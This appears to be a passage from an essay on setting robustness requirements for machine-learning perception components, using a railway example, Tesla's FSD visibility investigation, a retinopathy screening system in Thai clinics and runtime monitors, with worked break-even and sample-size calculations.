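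NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

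Tesla had foreseen such conditions. Its *Limitations and Warnings* (2023), a part of the Model 3 manual that dates from at least four months before the fatal crash, lists fog, direct sunlight and oncoming headlights among the conditions that can disturb the car's cruise control. A later manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, applies a similar warning to FSD itself.

It is unclear whether Tesla also *required* the system to cope with these conditions. In July 2026, after the crashes, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the distance at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and for the visibility or fog density at which each figure applies. It also asked how many test examples contained fog, glare or dust. Together, these items make up most of a robustness requirement. On present evidence, the change was foreseen, but no adequate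 requirement for it is publicly known.

The investigation has not concluded. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as open and put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million.

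Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed a less obvious failure in a medical system used in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs that nurses take of patients' eyes. Good photographs need a dark room, because pupils widen in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

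The developers had foreseen poor photographs and designed the system to reject them rather than risk a wrong answer. It rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months, including some with only a little blur or a dark area. Patients then faced a referral to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. The developers seem to have underestimated how common poor photographs would be, since dim rooms were normal in these clinics.

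In both cases, a better decision about which known conditions needed a requirement would have helped more than a longer brainstorming session. But two cases are too few to show how often missed failures are foreseeable, and unforeseen ones may be harder to recognise afterwards.

### When a requirement pays for itself

That decision depends on how often the change occurs. Suppose the railway learns in advance that the town's new lamps may flicker. Retraining the component would reduce the share of people it misses under flicker from 20% to 5%, but would raise misses on ordinary images from 1.00% to 1.02%.

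Let an encounter be one occasion on which the component has to detect a person, and let q be the share of encounters with flicker. The requirement reduces the total number of misses if

0.15 q > 0.0002 (1 − q),

so that

q / (1 − q) > 0.0002 / 0.15 = 1/750.

The requirement therefore pays if flicker occurs in more than about 1 in 750 encounters. The effect on either side of that line is far from symmetrical:

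| Share of encounters with flicker | Misses avoided per million encounters | Misses added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 198 | 1,302 fewer |
| 1 in 750 | 200 | 200 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 200 | 185 more |

The loss from leaving out the requirement when flicker is common is seven times the loss from including it when flicker is rare. If the engineers believe the frequency is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 but don't know which, they should include the requirement when they give 1 in 100 a probability of about 12% or more.

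They could also try to show that flicker is rare enough to ignore. By the same rule that gave the hours of test driving, excluding a frequency of 1 in 750 with 95% confidence takes about

3 × 750 = 2,250 independent encounters without flicker.

If flicker occurs once during the count, the number rises to about 3,560.

This is impractical on a main line. At the rate assumed earlier, one encounter per 10,000 operating hours, a hundred trains would have about 66 encounters a year and take 34 years to reach 2,250. A tram might meet 2,250 people in a day, but if the lamps are off that day, none of those encounters tests the effect of flicker. The encounters have to be spread over enough days, seasons and places to count as independent.

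Engineers can estimate q better by asking where the perturbation comes from. Suppose the town will install the lamps along 1% of the line, and half the trains that pass them do so after dark. If people are equally likely to be on the track everywhere and at all hours, q is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, and the requirement is worthwhile. Checking the map may raise the estimate further, because towns put lamps where people walk.

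The increase in errors on ordinary images is uncertain too. To measure a rise from 1.00% to 1.02% to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 1.9 million ordinary images for each version of the component. If they run both versions on the same images and only 0.1% of the answers change, about 96,000 images are enough. Without a test of that size, they can't tell whether retraining raises the error rate by 0.02 points or not at all, so the break-even frequency is also uncertain.

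A perturbation needs some positive reason to be on the list, such as a plan for new lamps or a report from a similar line. Suppose the railway instead included every perturbation that the data can't exclude. If each requirement added 0.02 percentage points to ordinary misses, 50 of them would double the miss rate from 1% to 2%. If none of the 50 perturbations ever occurred, the railway would have made its component worse for no benefit.

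Even a worthwhile requirement may prevent few accidents. In the example, with 66 encounters a year and flicker in 1% of them, the requirement prevents about one miss every 12 years. The expense of collecting images and running tests then matters as much as the lost accuracy, and replacing the lamps with ones that don't flicker may be cheaper than meeting the requirement.

### When some failures do more harm

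The break-even line of 1 in 750 treats all misses as equally harmful. Let hₚ be the average harm from a miss under the perturbation, and hₒ the harm from each additional error on ordinary images. The requirement then pays if

q / (1 − q) > (1/750) × (hₒ / hₚ).

| Situation | hₚ / hₒ | The requirement pays above | Encounters without the perturbation needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are equally harmful | 1 | 1 in 750 | 2,250 |
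| Dark bands hide the person for the whole approach, so the train can't correct the miss | 5 | 1 in 3,750 | 11,200 |
| The train already runs slowly in the condition | 0.1 | 1 in 75 | 225 |
| The additional errors are false alarms, each a thousandth as harmful as a miss | 1,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.25 million |

The last row shows why safety engineers accept requirements against very rare conditions when the only harm is some unnecessary braking. But false alarms usually do more harm than they seem to. Passengers can fall when a train brakes hard, and staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms may start to ignore them. In the Thai clinics, an unnecessary referral meant a journey for the patient, and a patient who couldn't afford the journey might go without a diagnosis. If a false alarm were a tenth as harmful as a miss instead of a thousandth, the threshold would move from 1 in 750,000 to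 1 in 7,500.

The two errors may also harm different people. The retraining in the example protects those who cross the track under the lamps and slightly increases the risk for everyone else. A railway might accept a small increase in total misses to keep one crossing from being far more dangerous than the others. The formula can't determine whether this is the right choice, but it does give the number of additional misses.

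### Searching for unknown weaknesses

Developers can look for failures that nobody predicted by having a program vary the scene and keep the changes that cause errors. Kang and colleagues found that light snowflakes whose brightness and direction a program had adjusted exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow, so an expert who tested only the heaviest snowfall would have missed some of them.

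A search program can vary only what its simulator contains, so a snow simulator won't reveal a problem with lamps. It may also find combinations that never occur, and training against those would bring back unnecessary requirements. Each finding therefore needs a frequency estimate before it goes on the list. A search that finds nothing may have been a poor one, which is the weakness of the train project's requirement VR3.3.

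Two independent teams can give a rough idea of how much remains. Suppose the first finds 12 kinds of failure, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 failures, which leaves an estimated 4 or so undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the obvious failures, and this overlap makes the search look more complete than it was.

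### Monitors and a narrower domain

A monitor is a separate program that watches the component in use and triggers a safe response, such as slowing the train, when something looks wrong. It can react to a condition that isn't on any list. Many monitors do this by measuring how much an input differs from the training data.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) stresses that unusual inputs and dangerous ones overlap only partly. The railway component might work well on a track covered in yellow leaves, even if it has never seen one, and miss a person in a dark coat on an ordinary afternoon. A monitor for unusual inputs would stop the first train and let the second continue. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge monitors by how well they detect the component's wrong answers. That test requires examples of the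 threats identified in a safety analysis, so the evidence for the monitor again depends partly on a list of foreseen threats.

In operation, the monitor usually can't check the component's answer, a limit that *Science of Safe AI* also notes. A second sensor can help with fog or a faulty camera, but according to Ferreira and colleagues, it doesn't help when the objects themselves have changed, for instance when a detector trained on summer images has to detect people in winter clothes.

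False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. Out of a million images, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,990, so only one alarm in 12 is genuine. At ten images a second, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would remove many of these, but it would also delay real warnings.

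Engineers will be tempted to make such a monitor less sensitive, or its alarms less intrusive. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA has asked what the company changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. It has also asked why a 2024 update turned the degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. These questions don't establish that either change contributed to a crash, but NHTSA is right to ask whether disturbing drivers less meant missing more hazards.

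A warning must also come early enough. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If the driver needs 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops after

30 × 2 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 135 metres.

A warning one second before impact leaves 30 metres. The monitor therefore has to respond to the glare itself, because by the time the system should have seen the car ahead, it may be too late for the driver to take over.

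Narrowing the operational design domain to exclude a condition means the component no longer has to detect people in it. The railway could have a human driver take over on the stretch with the new lamps. If 1% of encounters happen there and the component would miss 20% of those people, handing over removes 2,000 misses per million encounters, minus however many the driver misses. The location of a fixed stretch of track is known in advance, so the handover can always happen on time. Glare or fog has to be detected first, and if the system detects only 90% of cases, then at the same rates 200 of the 2,000 misses remain.

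A restriction also has to match what users believe about the system. Tesla's manual warns about fog and direct sun, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA has asked the company to explain that post, among other public statements. A driver who believes the post has little reason to take over when fog appears. Restrictions also leave work for other people, as in the Thai clinics, where someone else had to handle the fifth of cases that the system refused. A restriction can exclude a perturbation that nobody has noticed only by luck.

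### Reports from the field

When an unforeseen perturbation causes a failure in service, it can be added to the list, and Schnitzer and colleagues expect their own list of safety concerns to grow in this way. But somebody has to experience the failure first, and the response can be slow. The fatal Tesla crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility the next day, seven months after the crash. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

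Field data also omit some failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In a letter about Tesla's data, Senator Markey's office says that a car may send no data at all if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication equipment. The worst failures would then be the least likely to reach the list automatically. Near misses are also easy to lose, because there is no damage when a component fails to detect a person who steps aside in time.

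A reported failure can also continue after an attempted repair. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, updated its whole fleet in November 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A repair for failures caused by flickering lamps could fail in the same way, although Waymo's failure didn't come from a perturbation.

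A period without misses after such a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The railway would need 59 independent encounters under flicker without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the retrained component misses fewer than 5% of people under flicker. At 66 encounters a year, with flicker in 1% of them, that would take about 90 years. The engineers would instead have to place dummies under the lamps, at different distances and on different nights, and count how many the component detects.
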